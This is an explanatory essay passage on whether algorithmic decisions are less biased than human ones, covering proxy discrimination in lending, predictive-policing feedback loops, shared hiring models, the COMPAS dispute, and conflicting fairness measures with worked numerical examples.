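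Deleting the protected trait therefore may not remove all of the bias. At a hypothetical bank, officers approve 70 percent of applicants from group A and 50 percent from group B, although both groups repay equally well. The bank trains a model on those decisions, removing group membership from the data and keeping only the address. Half of the applicants live in the north of the city, where four out of five belong to group A, and half live in the south, where four out of five belong to group B. The officers approved 66 percent of northerners and 54 percent of southerners, so the model scores northerners 66 and southerners 54. The average score is 63.6 for group A and 56.4 for group B.

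Removing the trait reduced the gap from 20 points to about 7, but the model still reproduces some of the officers' bias, and it now also underrates members of group A who live in the south. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor, considers blocking such information ineffective. In the Hastings Law Journal, he proposes altering the training data instead, so that the model's results don't burden one group.

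It is hard to say when a lender or employer should drop a useful predictor that is also a proxy for race. Barocas and Selbst discuss Evolv, a firm that predicted which workers would soon quit. Evolv found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors, but left it out because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst admit that there is no clear rule for how relevant a fact must be to justify using it when it also reveals a person's race.

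Lee is aware of the danger. In one story in *AI 2041*, an insurance AI ends up discriminating by caste through correlations in its data, according to a summary on the blog tianpan.co. That story is hard to reconcile with his advice to give a credit model nearly all the data on an applicant's phone.

### Patrols that find what they look for

All of these models learn from existing records. A police force that uses a model to plan patrols also creates new records, because officers find crime where they are sent.

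Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested a crime-prediction algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They first compared police records of drug arrests in 2010 with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two poor, largely non-white areas had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them, but estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. Lum and Isaac then ran the arrest records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police. The algorithm flagged the places with the highest predicted crime for each day of 2011. If police had followed these predictions, Black people would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

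Lum and Isaac reconstructed the predictions using PredPol's public algorithm, and did not use predictions that the company had supplied to a police force, as The Markup (2021) points out. The survey also measures drug use, while police may arrest people for dealing, which could happen in different places. PredPol said in its defence that its algorithm doesn't use race, but it does use the locations of past crimes, which are a proxy for race in a segregated city.

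A loop can start even when two districts have equal crime. Suppose an officer who spends a day in either district has a 10 percent chance of finding an offence, but because of past habits, police records show 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. If the force divides its next 1,000 patrol days in proportion to the records, it will find about 60 more offences in the first district and 40 more in the second. The first district will still have 60 percent of recorded offences, and the new data will seem to confirm the old. If the force instead sends its officer every day to the district with more records, it will find about 100 more offences in the first district and none in the second. The first district's share will rise from 60 to 80 percent, although crime is the same in both.

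Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the proportional version mathematically. They represent the records as coloured balls in an urn. Each day the force draws a ball, patrols the district of that colour, puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. Let *x* be the first district's share of the balls, and let *a* and *b* be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to the first and second districts. The first district's expected share of newly found crime is then

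*xa* / (*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*).

If *a* equals *b*, this is *x*, so a mistaken share does not tend to correct itself. If *a* is even slightly larger than *b*, it is larger than *x* for any *x* between 0 and 1, and the first district's share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two districts with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent. The second has about 52 percent of the crime, but in the long run it gets all the patrols.

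A simulation of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents showed the same pattern. The busier area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but the model eventually assigned it 100 percent. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. Giving these reports the same weight as crimes discovered by officers reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

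Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discoveries, with a larger share discarded where patrols are more frequent. In the example with equal crime, the force would discard 60 percent of the 60 new records from the first district and 40 percent of the 40 from the second, leaving 24 from each. In simulations, this brought PredPol's predictions close to the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. But the researchers assume that officers find crime, and residents report it, in line with the true rates. They acknowledge that the repair might fail if, for example, people in one district are less willing to call the police.

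### Inheriting bias and amplifying it

Saying that AI "amplifies" bias, as critics often do, requires more evidence than saying that it inherits bias. A model inherits a bias when its label or examples are biased and its inputs let it distinguish the groups, directly or by proxy. The resulting gap may well be smaller than the original, as at the bank with northern and southern applicants, where it shrank from 20 points to 7. A model trained on all the decisions of the ten loan officers whose opposite biases cancelled out would learn their average, which has no gap.

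The gap grows only if something else happens, such as the bank applying a cutoff. Suppose the same bank lends to everybody with a score of at least 60. All the northerners now get loans and none of the southerners do, so the bank approves 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. The gap was 20 points under the officers and is now 60, though the model's scores haven't changed. Sending every patrol to the district with the most records has a similar effect.

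The other possibility is feedback, which requires that decisions produce the data for the next round and that nobody corrects for this. Lum and Isaac tested it by assuming that extra patrols raise recorded crime by 20 percent in the places they visit, and the algorithm then predicted a growing concentration of crime there. Because they assumed the 20 percent, the test shows what would follow if police behaved that way and doesn't measure how they do behave. Gebru's *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) argues that the same thing happens with hiring tools, including Amazon's, because biased hiring creates more biased training data. This is plausible, but the reports about Amazon describe an experiment that the company dropped, and they don't show that this feedback ever occurred there.

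### Whether the data are to blame

In June 2020, a program for sharpening blurred portraits turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that such systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru, then at Google, replied that biased datasets do not account for all the harms of machine learning.

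LeCun may well have been right about the portrait program. Gebru's argument is stronger in general, although the dispute depends partly on what counts as data. Obermeyer and colleagues call the label part of the data. But the hospital's billing records were accurate, and the mistake was the decision to use bills as a measure of sickness. A lender's cutoff and a police force's patrol rule aren't data in any ordinary sense, and either can turn a small difference into a large one. In her chapter, Gebru also points to the people who design a test, whose ideas about who suits a job will shape it.

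Defenders of AI can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that bad labels mislead people too. A police commander who studies a map of past arrests will send officers to the same streets as the software. Lum and Isaac note that human analysts often used the same data, and that this also led to unequal policing in many cases. The hospital's doctors could look beyond the health program's score, but they did little to correct it. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the scheme. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9 percent.

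Lum and Isaac answer that the software still makes matters worse in one respect. A police chief could be expected to justify where the patrols went, whereas a program that few people understand makes the same choice seem scientific. This is a serious objection to how police forces use such programs, but it concerns who answers for the bias. A chief who has to give reasons may still send the patrols to the same streets.

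## The case that the comparison misleads

It makes little difference to residents whether a police chief or a program is more biased if both would send patrols to the same streets. Some legal scholars and computer scientists conclude from such cases that asking whether AI or humans are more biased is a poor question, because even a correct answer can leave the real problem unsolved.

### Prediction as a mirror

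The law professor Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that all prediction works like a mirror of the past. A judge's guess that a defendant will reoffend and a program's calculation of the chance both depend on old patterns continuing. The program reflects digital records precisely, while the judge reflects remembered cases less clearly. If police arrested black people more often than white people in the past, both will predict that the disparity will continue.

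Mayson calculated from FBI and census figures that the black arrest rate in the United States in 2017 was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except drunk driving, liquor law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery, it was about seven times as high.

Such a gap has two possible explanations, and Mayson complains that people on both sides assume one without saying so. The first is that the records distort reality. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested black people for it much more often. A court can sometimes deal with this by predicting something other than arrest. If no available record represents crime fairly, she says, the court has no basis for predicting crime.

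The other explanation is that groups really commit a given crime at different rates. Mayson attributes such differences to social and economic conditions, not to any innate tendency. White men, for instance, commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime because they control high-stakes finance. Where the difference is real, an accurate prediction will reflect it, whether a person or a program makes it. A program altered to ignore the difference would miss more of the crimes committed by the group with the higher rate, and most of the victims would belong to the same group, since most crime takes place within racial groups.

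Mayson's argument explains where unequal predictions come from, but it doesn't show that judges and programs pass on the same amount of inequality. The bank model given only addresses narrowed the officers' gap, but applying a cutoff made it wider than before. How much past inequality a person or program passes on has to be measured case by case.

Mayson proposes changing the response to risk. Suppose a program predicts that a defendant will probably miss his court date. The court can jail him, or it can send him a reminder and pay his bus fare. If black defendants get higher scores on average, the same scores put more of them in jail under the first policy and get more of them help under the second. In the hospital program, a high score brought extra nursing, so black patients were harmed because their scores were too low. We can therefore learn little from the size of a gap in scores without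 knowing what a high score leads to.

### What the institution does with the score

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make this point about software in general in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Programmers learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore what lies outside it. Selbst and colleagues think this is a mistake when the goal is fairness, because fairness is a property of social systems such as courts and labour markets, not of the tools used in them.

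A program might flag 30 of every 100 defendants as high risk in each of two groups, A and B. If the judge releases half of the flagged defendants from group A but only a fifth from group B, the court detains 15 of every 100 people in group A and 24 in group B. An auditor who tests the program would find no gap in how often it flags each group, even though their detention rates differ by 9 percentage points. A manufacturer's guarantee that its tool keeps disparities below a certain level is therefore of little use if judges follow the tool only some of the time.

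A score can also change what an institution is trying to do. Selbst and colleagues list seven reasons for punishing people, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A program that predicts reoffending mainly serves one of them, keeping dangerous people in custody, and courts may come to favour that purpose because they now have a score for it. This is a problem for Lee's claim that AI beats judges at fair sentencing, because the claim assumes some agreement about what a sentence is for.

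Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, asks what would happen if a risk score were perfect. In an example with 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, 100 from group A and 200 from group B would commit a crime if released before trial. A perfect score identifies exactly those 300 people, and the court detains them. The court makes no mistakes, but it detains group B at twice the rate of group A. Green objects that discrimination helped create the conditions that put black Americans at higher risk, so the court punishes them for a disadvantage society imposed. Detention then makes conviction more likely and later employment less likely.

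Compare this with a judge who detains 150 people from each group by drawing lots. The judge has no gap in detention rates and so looks less biased than the perfect score. But on average 255 of the 300 people in jail would have committed no crime. Hardly anyone would prefer this judge, which suggests that "less biased" is a bad guide when it stands alone. (Comparing the two groups' error rates wouldn't settle it either. The lottery makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, so it shows no gap on that measure, and neither does the perfect score.)

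Green calls the usual approach "formal" because it examines only the moment of decision. His "substantive" alternative looks at what comes before and after. In college admissions, that would mean narrowing the gap between black and white pupils' schooling and creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree, so that rejection does less harm. In bail, it would mean reducing the conditions that lead to crime and relying less on detention.

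Green and Mayson disagree about whether scoring defendants helps or hinders such reforms. Green thinks risk scores make pretrial detention look legitimate and divert attention from alternatives. Mayson thinks they reveal, in numbers, an inequality that was hidden when judges relied on private impressions. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether a court publishes the numbers and whether anyone with power objects to them.

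### The tool and the people behind it

Lee's slogan treats AI and humans as separate. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who created the image collection ImageNet and co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, rejects that separation. Tools "don't have independent values", she said in a 2024 interview in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values". She concluded that people have to develop and govern the technology responsibly.

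Lee could accept nearly all of this, since he also traces bias to people, but he draws a different conclusion. If a bank's managers choose the label, the past loans and the 10 percent cutoff, then comparing "the model" with "the loan officers" really means comparing two groups of staff. The managers and engineers decide once, in advance, for everybody, while the officers decide one file at a time. The managers' method may well treat women better, but "AI isn't biased" is an odd way to describe that, and it leaves out the managers.

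Li's phrase also has a weakness. Nothing suggests that the makers of the hospital program valued white patients' health more than black patients' health. The program was biased because they chose medical bills as a label. They were responsible for that choice, but the bias didn't express anybody's values, so good values among developers won't be enough to prevent similar cases.

The separation matters most when something goes wrong. A manager whose recruiters turned away women would have to answer for it. If the manager used a program instead, what Mayson calls its "scientific aura" would make it easier to blame the software.

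### Ten employers, one model

Everything so far concerns one institution at a time. Software also differs from people in that thousands of institutions can use the same copy.

Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is one in five. If they use five different models, with two employers sharing each, it is one in 3,125.

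The applicant can expect two wrongful rejections in each of these cases. A researcher who compares error rates, or gaps between groups, one decision at a time will therefore find the shared model exactly as good as the ten separate recruiters. The difference appears only when someone tracks the same applicant across employers.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman were among the scholars who raised this possibility in theory, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). Creel later helped measure it in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current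 employees from random people in pymetrics's own database. It stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days.

The models recommended against 41.8 percent of applications on average. If every position had that rejection rate and rejections were independent, about 3 percent of people applying to four positions would be rejected for all four. In fact, 10 percent were. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected for all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 under the same assumptions. Bommasani and colleagues used a better baseline that allows for each position's own rejection rate, and the share of people rejected for every position exceeded it for every number of applications.

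They then looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies probably had few vendors in common, and some may have used no algorithm. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what would be expected by chance. For profiles sent to four jobs, it was 29 percent, compared with an expected 33 percent.

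This supports the worry about shared models, but the comparison is flawed because the economists made their fictitious applicants equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Ten careful recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, and they acknowledge that this affects their finding about repeated rejection. Some of the excess in repeated rejections may therefore be justified.

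The two sets of figures also show that correlation isn't the only thing that matters. An applicant to four jobs was about three times as likely to fail at all four in the experiment as with pymetrics, because the companies in the experiment contacted only about a quarter of applicants. An applicant might sensibly prefer a lenient shared model to ten harsh, independent recruiters. However, a recommendation from pymetrics is worth less than a call from an employer, since it only gets the applicant considered.

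No applicant with usable results in the study was rejected by every model. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and the least successful of the 939 with usable results got 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every job. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to try 25 models to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

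The same records show how an average can hide bias between groups. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. That gap is acceptable under US regulators' rule of thumb that a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. But employers hire for particular jobs, and when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6 percent of those with enough data fell short of the four-fifths threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. These positions received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model. A buyer who checked only the product's overall rates would have missed these disparities.

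### A better algorithm and worse hiring

Shared models can also make hiring worse for employers, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Jon Kleinberg had argued in 2019 that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. The 2021 paper models two firms that hire one person each, in random order, from the same applicants. Each firm can rank applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

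An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. A recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent. The algorithm ranks her first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and third 15 percent. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so one of them gets her 85 percent of the time.

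If both use their own recruiters, the firm that goes first hires her 60 percent of the time. When it misses her, the other firm's recruiter chooses between her and one remaining ordinary applicant, and picks her 70 percent of the time. That adds 28 points, so one of the firms hires her 88 percent of the time. The less accurate recruiters do better together because the second can correct the first one's mistake. But each firm improves its own chances by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both switch and end up slightly worse off.

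The loss in this example is small, and newer work shows that it has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos prove for a more general version of the model that the total value of the people hired is always at least half of the best achievable total. The proof covers any number of firms and sources of advice, provided that each firm chooses what is best for itself. It also assumes, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. A ranking that consistently places strong applicants from one group below weaker applicants from another breaks that assumption. The guarantee weakens as this kind of bias gets worse, and in extreme cases it disappears. It also covers only the quality of the people hired, not what happens to applicants whom every firm rejects.

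### Somebody still has to decide

One reply to all these critics is that a court can't wait for society to become equal before deciding whether to release or detain a defendant. If it rejects a risk score, the judge decides without one, and judges' unaided decisions also have a track record.

Mayson makes this reply herself, so her article is less hostile to algorithms than its title suggests. She thinks judges' unaided predictions are "very likely to be worse". Judges consider many of the same facts as the programs, including criminal history, so they pass on the same inequality. They may also add their own prejudice, and nobody can inspect their reasoning. She cites a 2016 review of risk tools in probation and parole that found structured assessments more accurate and reliable than unstructured ones. Her evidence on race is less direct, consisting largely of unexplained racial disparities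 in charging, detention and sentencing. She concedes that researchers urgently need to compare the two methods in practice.

When the stakes are high and nobody understands the likely effects of software, Selbst and colleagues advise studying what might happen before introducing it. This is sensible advice for a court whose present practice is tolerable. But where judges are treating defendants very unequally, delay also harms people, and only comparing the software with those judges can show how many.

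The critics have a stronger argument when they object to having only two options. In the example with the perfect score, the court detained 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. If it could safely release half of the detained people in each group, with supervision or practical help, the gap would fall from 10 points to 5. Better prediction could not narrow the gap, because the predictions were already perfect.

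The comparison also has to cover more than one lender. A bank that wants to replace its loan officers with a model should find out whether the model's gap between men and women is smaller than the officers'. It should then ask how many other local lenders have bought the same model, because they may all wrongly refuse the same woman.

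## Why measures of bias disagree

A bank can measure the gap between men and women in the share of applicants it approves, the share of creditworthy applicants it rejects, or the share of approved borrowers who repay. A model may have a smaller gap than the loan officers on one of these measures and a larger gap on another, so whether it is "less biased" depends on the measure. Researchers learned this largely from a dispute over a risk score for criminal defendants.

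### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Northpointe developed it in the late 1990s to help manage people already in the correctional system, not for sentencing. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they entered jail, and the program produced risk scores from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

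In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused the program of bias against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains ProPublica's method. Reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court records. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets, and they grouped medium and high scores together as higher risk. The main results cover 7,214 defendants.

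The program had flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested, or 45 percent, and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who were not rearrested, or 23 percent. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, giving a low score to 48 percent of those who were rearrested, compared with 28 percent of rearrested black defendants.

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says that Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the charge. The company argued that flagged black and white defendants posed about the same risk, and ProPublica's own tables support this. Police rearrested 63 percent of the black defendants the program flagged and 59 percent of the white ones.

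Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, analysed 5,278 of the defendants and sided with Northpointe in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Among people with high scores, 75 percent of black and 73 percent of white defendants were rearrested, compared with 56 and 53 percent for medium scores and 35 and 29 percent for low ones. The researchers also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. But when they counted only high scores as a warning, the program still wrongly flagged 14 percent of black defendants and 5 percent of white ones. The gap was smaller in percentage points than before, but the ratio was larger.

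The gap in wrongful flags also remains after other checks. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a flag were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's data that both sides had missed. The records ended too early to follow people scored after April 1, 2014 for two full years. ProPublica dropped those who had not been rearrested but kept 998 who had. Removing these 998 doesn't change the rates of wrongful flags, which are calculated only from people without a new arrest. It lowers the share of flagged defendants who were rearrested to 55 percent for black defendants and 49 percent for white ones, so the shares that Northpointe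 found nearly equal are slightly further apart.

Measured bias also depends on how long researchers follow people. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, compared how soon police rearrested black and white defendants in the same risk category. They found no racial difference at first, but a significant one emerged in the low-risk category after about nine months. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports racial bias of 12 to 19 percent in the COMPAS data, depending on the statistical method. It calls this evidence causal, which is correct only if the recorded variables capture every other relevant difference between defendants.

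### Four measures of one score

The parties to this dispute could all calculate correctly and still reach different verdicts. The table shows four common measures calculated from ProPublica's original figures. A low score counts as approval because it favours release.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | People with low scores ÷ everyone in the group | 41% | 65% |
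| False positive rate | Non-reoffenders flagged ÷ all non-reoffenders | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | Reoffenders not flagged ÷ all reoffenders | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | Flagged people who reoffend ÷ everyone flagged | 63% | 59% |

A program is fair by any one of these measures if the two groups' figures match. A related test, *calibration*, applies to each score instead of one cutoff. For example, 30 percent of the people in each group with a 30 percent risk score should go on to reoffend.

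Equal approval rates are the easiest measure to check, because checking them doesn't require waiting to see who reoffends. Bargh (2026) notes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that many legal and professional frameworks use this measure. The American four-fifths rule for hiring is a loose version of it. Chouldechova considers equal approval rates hard to justify for predicting crime, since they ignore whether people reoffend.

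ProPublica's measure, the false positive rate, matters most to defendants who will not reoffend, because it is their chance of being flagged anyway. Suppose a court gave every flagged defendant an extra year in jail. By Chouldechova's reasoning, the average extra time for defendants who would not reoffend is the false positive rate multiplied by 12 months. In Broward County, that is about 5.4 months for black defendants and 2.8 for white defendants.

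Northpointe's measure instead addresses a concern for judges. If a 7 meant a 60 percent risk for one race and a 40 percent risk for the other, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race, which the measure is meant to prevent.

### Why the gaps can't all close

Chouldechova proved that the two sides' measures will almost always conflict. For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants in group A reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. A score flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It then wrongly flags 40 percent of the people in group A who don't reoffend, but only 10 percent of those in group B.

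| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 80 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The score treats the groups identically on two measures, yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a flag. Chouldechova's formula shows why. If *p* is the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends), then

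false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value × (1 − false negative rate).

For group A this is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 40 percent. For group B it is 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 10 percent. Only the first factor differs between the groups, and for each group it depends entirely on the share of its members who reoffend.

A court could make the false positive rates match, but it would make more mistakes overall. To lower group A's rate to 10 percent while keeping the predictive value at 60 percent, it could flag only 125 people in that group, 75 of them reoffenders, and would miss 425 reoffenders instead of 200. Alternatively, it could raise group B's rate to 40 percent by flagging another 240 people there who would not reoffend. Only 27 percent of the people flagged in group B would then be reoffenders, and nobody in group A would benefit.

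Chouldechova calculated that in Broward County, matching the false positive rates while keeping predictive values equal would mean missing about 70 percent of black reoffenders. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let predictive values differ, which a court could do by using a different cutoff for each group. That would reduce the gap ProPublica found, but two defendants with the same score could be treated differently because of race.

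Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that doesn't depend on a cutoff. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups.

The example is enough to show the problem. If the scores are calibrated, the predicted risks in each group must add up to the number of reoffenders. Let *r* be the average score of reoffenders and *n* the average score of non-reoffenders, the same in both groups. Then:

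- in group A, 500*r* + 500*n* = 500, so *n* = 1 − *r*;
- in group B, 200*r* + 800*n* = 200, so *n* = (1 − *r*) / 4.

When base rates differ, both equations hold only if *r* is 1 and *n* is 0, meaning that every reoffender gets a score of 100 percent and everyone else gets zero. A score can therefore meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates, which make the two equations identical. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but don't guarantee that a particular score will.

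Coming close doesn't help much, because a score that nearly meets all three conditions needs nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. But better prediction does ease the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that for a score calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of the violations equals the score's average squared error multiplied by a number that reflects how differently the groups behave. Halving the error halves that total. Adjustments that leave accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another. (Violations in opposite directions can cancel out in this sum, so a small total doesn't guarantee that each violation is small.)

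This lends some support to Lee's hope that engineers can reduce bias with better data, but that support doesn't extend to approval rates. Even a perfect score would flag half of group A and a fifth of group B. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes that equal approval rates conflict with both calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ.

Both sides' measures have serious defects. Suppose police start arresting more people from group A for trivial reasons, which adds 500 harmless people who all get low scores. The false positive rate falls from 40 to 20 percent, although the program still wrongly flags the same 200 people. Calibration can be just as misleading. A program that gives everyone in group A a score of 50 percent and everyone in group B a score of 20 percent can be perfectly calibrated, even though its scores depend only on group. With a cutoff of 30 percent, the court would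 detain all of group A and none of group B.

False positives seem the more urgent concern when courts decide whom to jail before trial, since each one may put a harmless person in jail. But a court that looks only at the gap in false positives between two groups could close it by jailing more harmless people from the group with fewer. It also needs to look at how many people are harmed.

### Judges face the same arithmetic

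These proofs apply to human decisions as well as to computers. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their result is "equally true" for a system of human decision-makers. A judge who sorts defendants into risky and safe, and sometimes makes mistakes, will fail at least one of the tests whenever base rates differ. Critics can therefore find a measure that shows bias in any such judge or program.

This makes comparisons easy to manipulate, even unintentionally. Suppose an invented judge decides the same 2,000 cases as the score above and detains half of the reoffenders in each group. The judge also wrongly detains 150 people from group A and 160 from group B. If the court detains everyone the program flags, the results are:

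| | Program | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in false positive rates | 30 points | 10 points |
| Gap in predictive values | 0 points | 24 points |
| Gap in approval rates | 30 points | 14 points |
| Reoffenders detained | 420 | 350 |
| Harmless people detained | 280 | 310 |

Defenders and critics of Lee's claim could both quote this table accurately. The judge is much less biased than the program by ProPublica's main measure, but by Northpointe's, the program is unbiased and the judge is considerably biased. The program also detains fewer harmless people overall, but more of them belong to group A.

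### Arrests are not crimes

All these calculations treat people who are arrested again as having reoffended, and everyone else as not having reoffended. Chouldechova warns that many offenders are never caught, citing FBI figures in which police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the measured base rates will differ even if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

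Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The records will show base rates of 30 and 20 percent. A score calibrated to those records will give the first group higher risks, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate. The impossibility results would make the resulting gap seem unavoidable, even though unequal policing caused it.

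Using arrests to measure offending makes black defendants look worse than they are in Mayson's marijuana example, but *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found a different pattern for violence. The study covered about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. For assault and robbery, police were generally more likely to arrest white offenders than black ones. Arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for both groups once the researchers allowed for differences between states.

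Lower arrest rates in places with more black offenders largely explained the pattern for assault and robbery. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating less serious violence against black victims, or that black residents may be less willing to cooperate with police they distrust. The researchers could study only crimes that police knew about, so they couldn't determine how often each group offends.

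COMPAS's general score counts arrests for both minor and serious offences, so the Broward data may mix errors in both directions. A court could instead rely on arrests for violent offences, where police have less discretion, but Fogliato and colleagues doubt that even these reliably measure offending.

### The last people approved

Economists often use a test, dating back to Gary Becker, that doesn't require agreement about base rates. If a bank makes women meet a higher standard than men, the women it approves should repay more often. The simplest version compares the repayment rates of all approved women and all approved men.

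That version can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. Of 100 approved men, 60 have a 90 percent chance and 40 have a 55 percent chance, so about 76 repay. Of 100 approved women, 20 have a 90 percent chance and 80 have a 55 percent chance, so about 62 repay. The test would indicate that the bank favoured women, even though the bank used the same cutoff for everyone. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*, because people who were never close to the cutoff affect the average.

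The marginal test compares only the last people approved in each group. In the example, they have a 55 percent chance of repaying in both groups, so the bank passes. But researchers usually can't tell who was only just approved. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* applies the test to judges, because random assignment of cases can make it possible to identify the marginal defendants.

Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar white defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 90 commit misconduct before trial, and the lenient judge releases 700, of whom 120 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 100 more, those 100 account for the extra 30 cases, a misconduct rate of 30 percent. If the same calculation for black defendants gives 20 percent, the judges are requiring black defendants to be lower-risk than white defendants before releasing them.

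A gap at the margin can come from mistaken beliefs or systematic errors as well as from judges' dislike of black defendants, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of work by the economist Peter Hull. The cause may not matter much to a defendant who stays in jail, but it matters for the remedy, since a judge who misreads risk could benefit from an accurate score, while a hostile judge might ignore it.

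The test can also fail because judges may care about more than misconduct, such as whether a defendant has small children at home. If one group has more parents near the cutoff, the last people released from each group could have different risks even though the judge applies the same standard to every race. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2024) prove in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that outcome tests are logically invalid when decisions can depend flexibly on other considerations.

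The test can also miss discrimination. A judge might use race to predict risk, and so treat defendants who differ only in race differently. If those predictions were accurate on average, the last people released would be equally risky in each group, and the judge would pass. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) found evidence of this kind of discrimination in New York City, along with racial bias that the test can detect.

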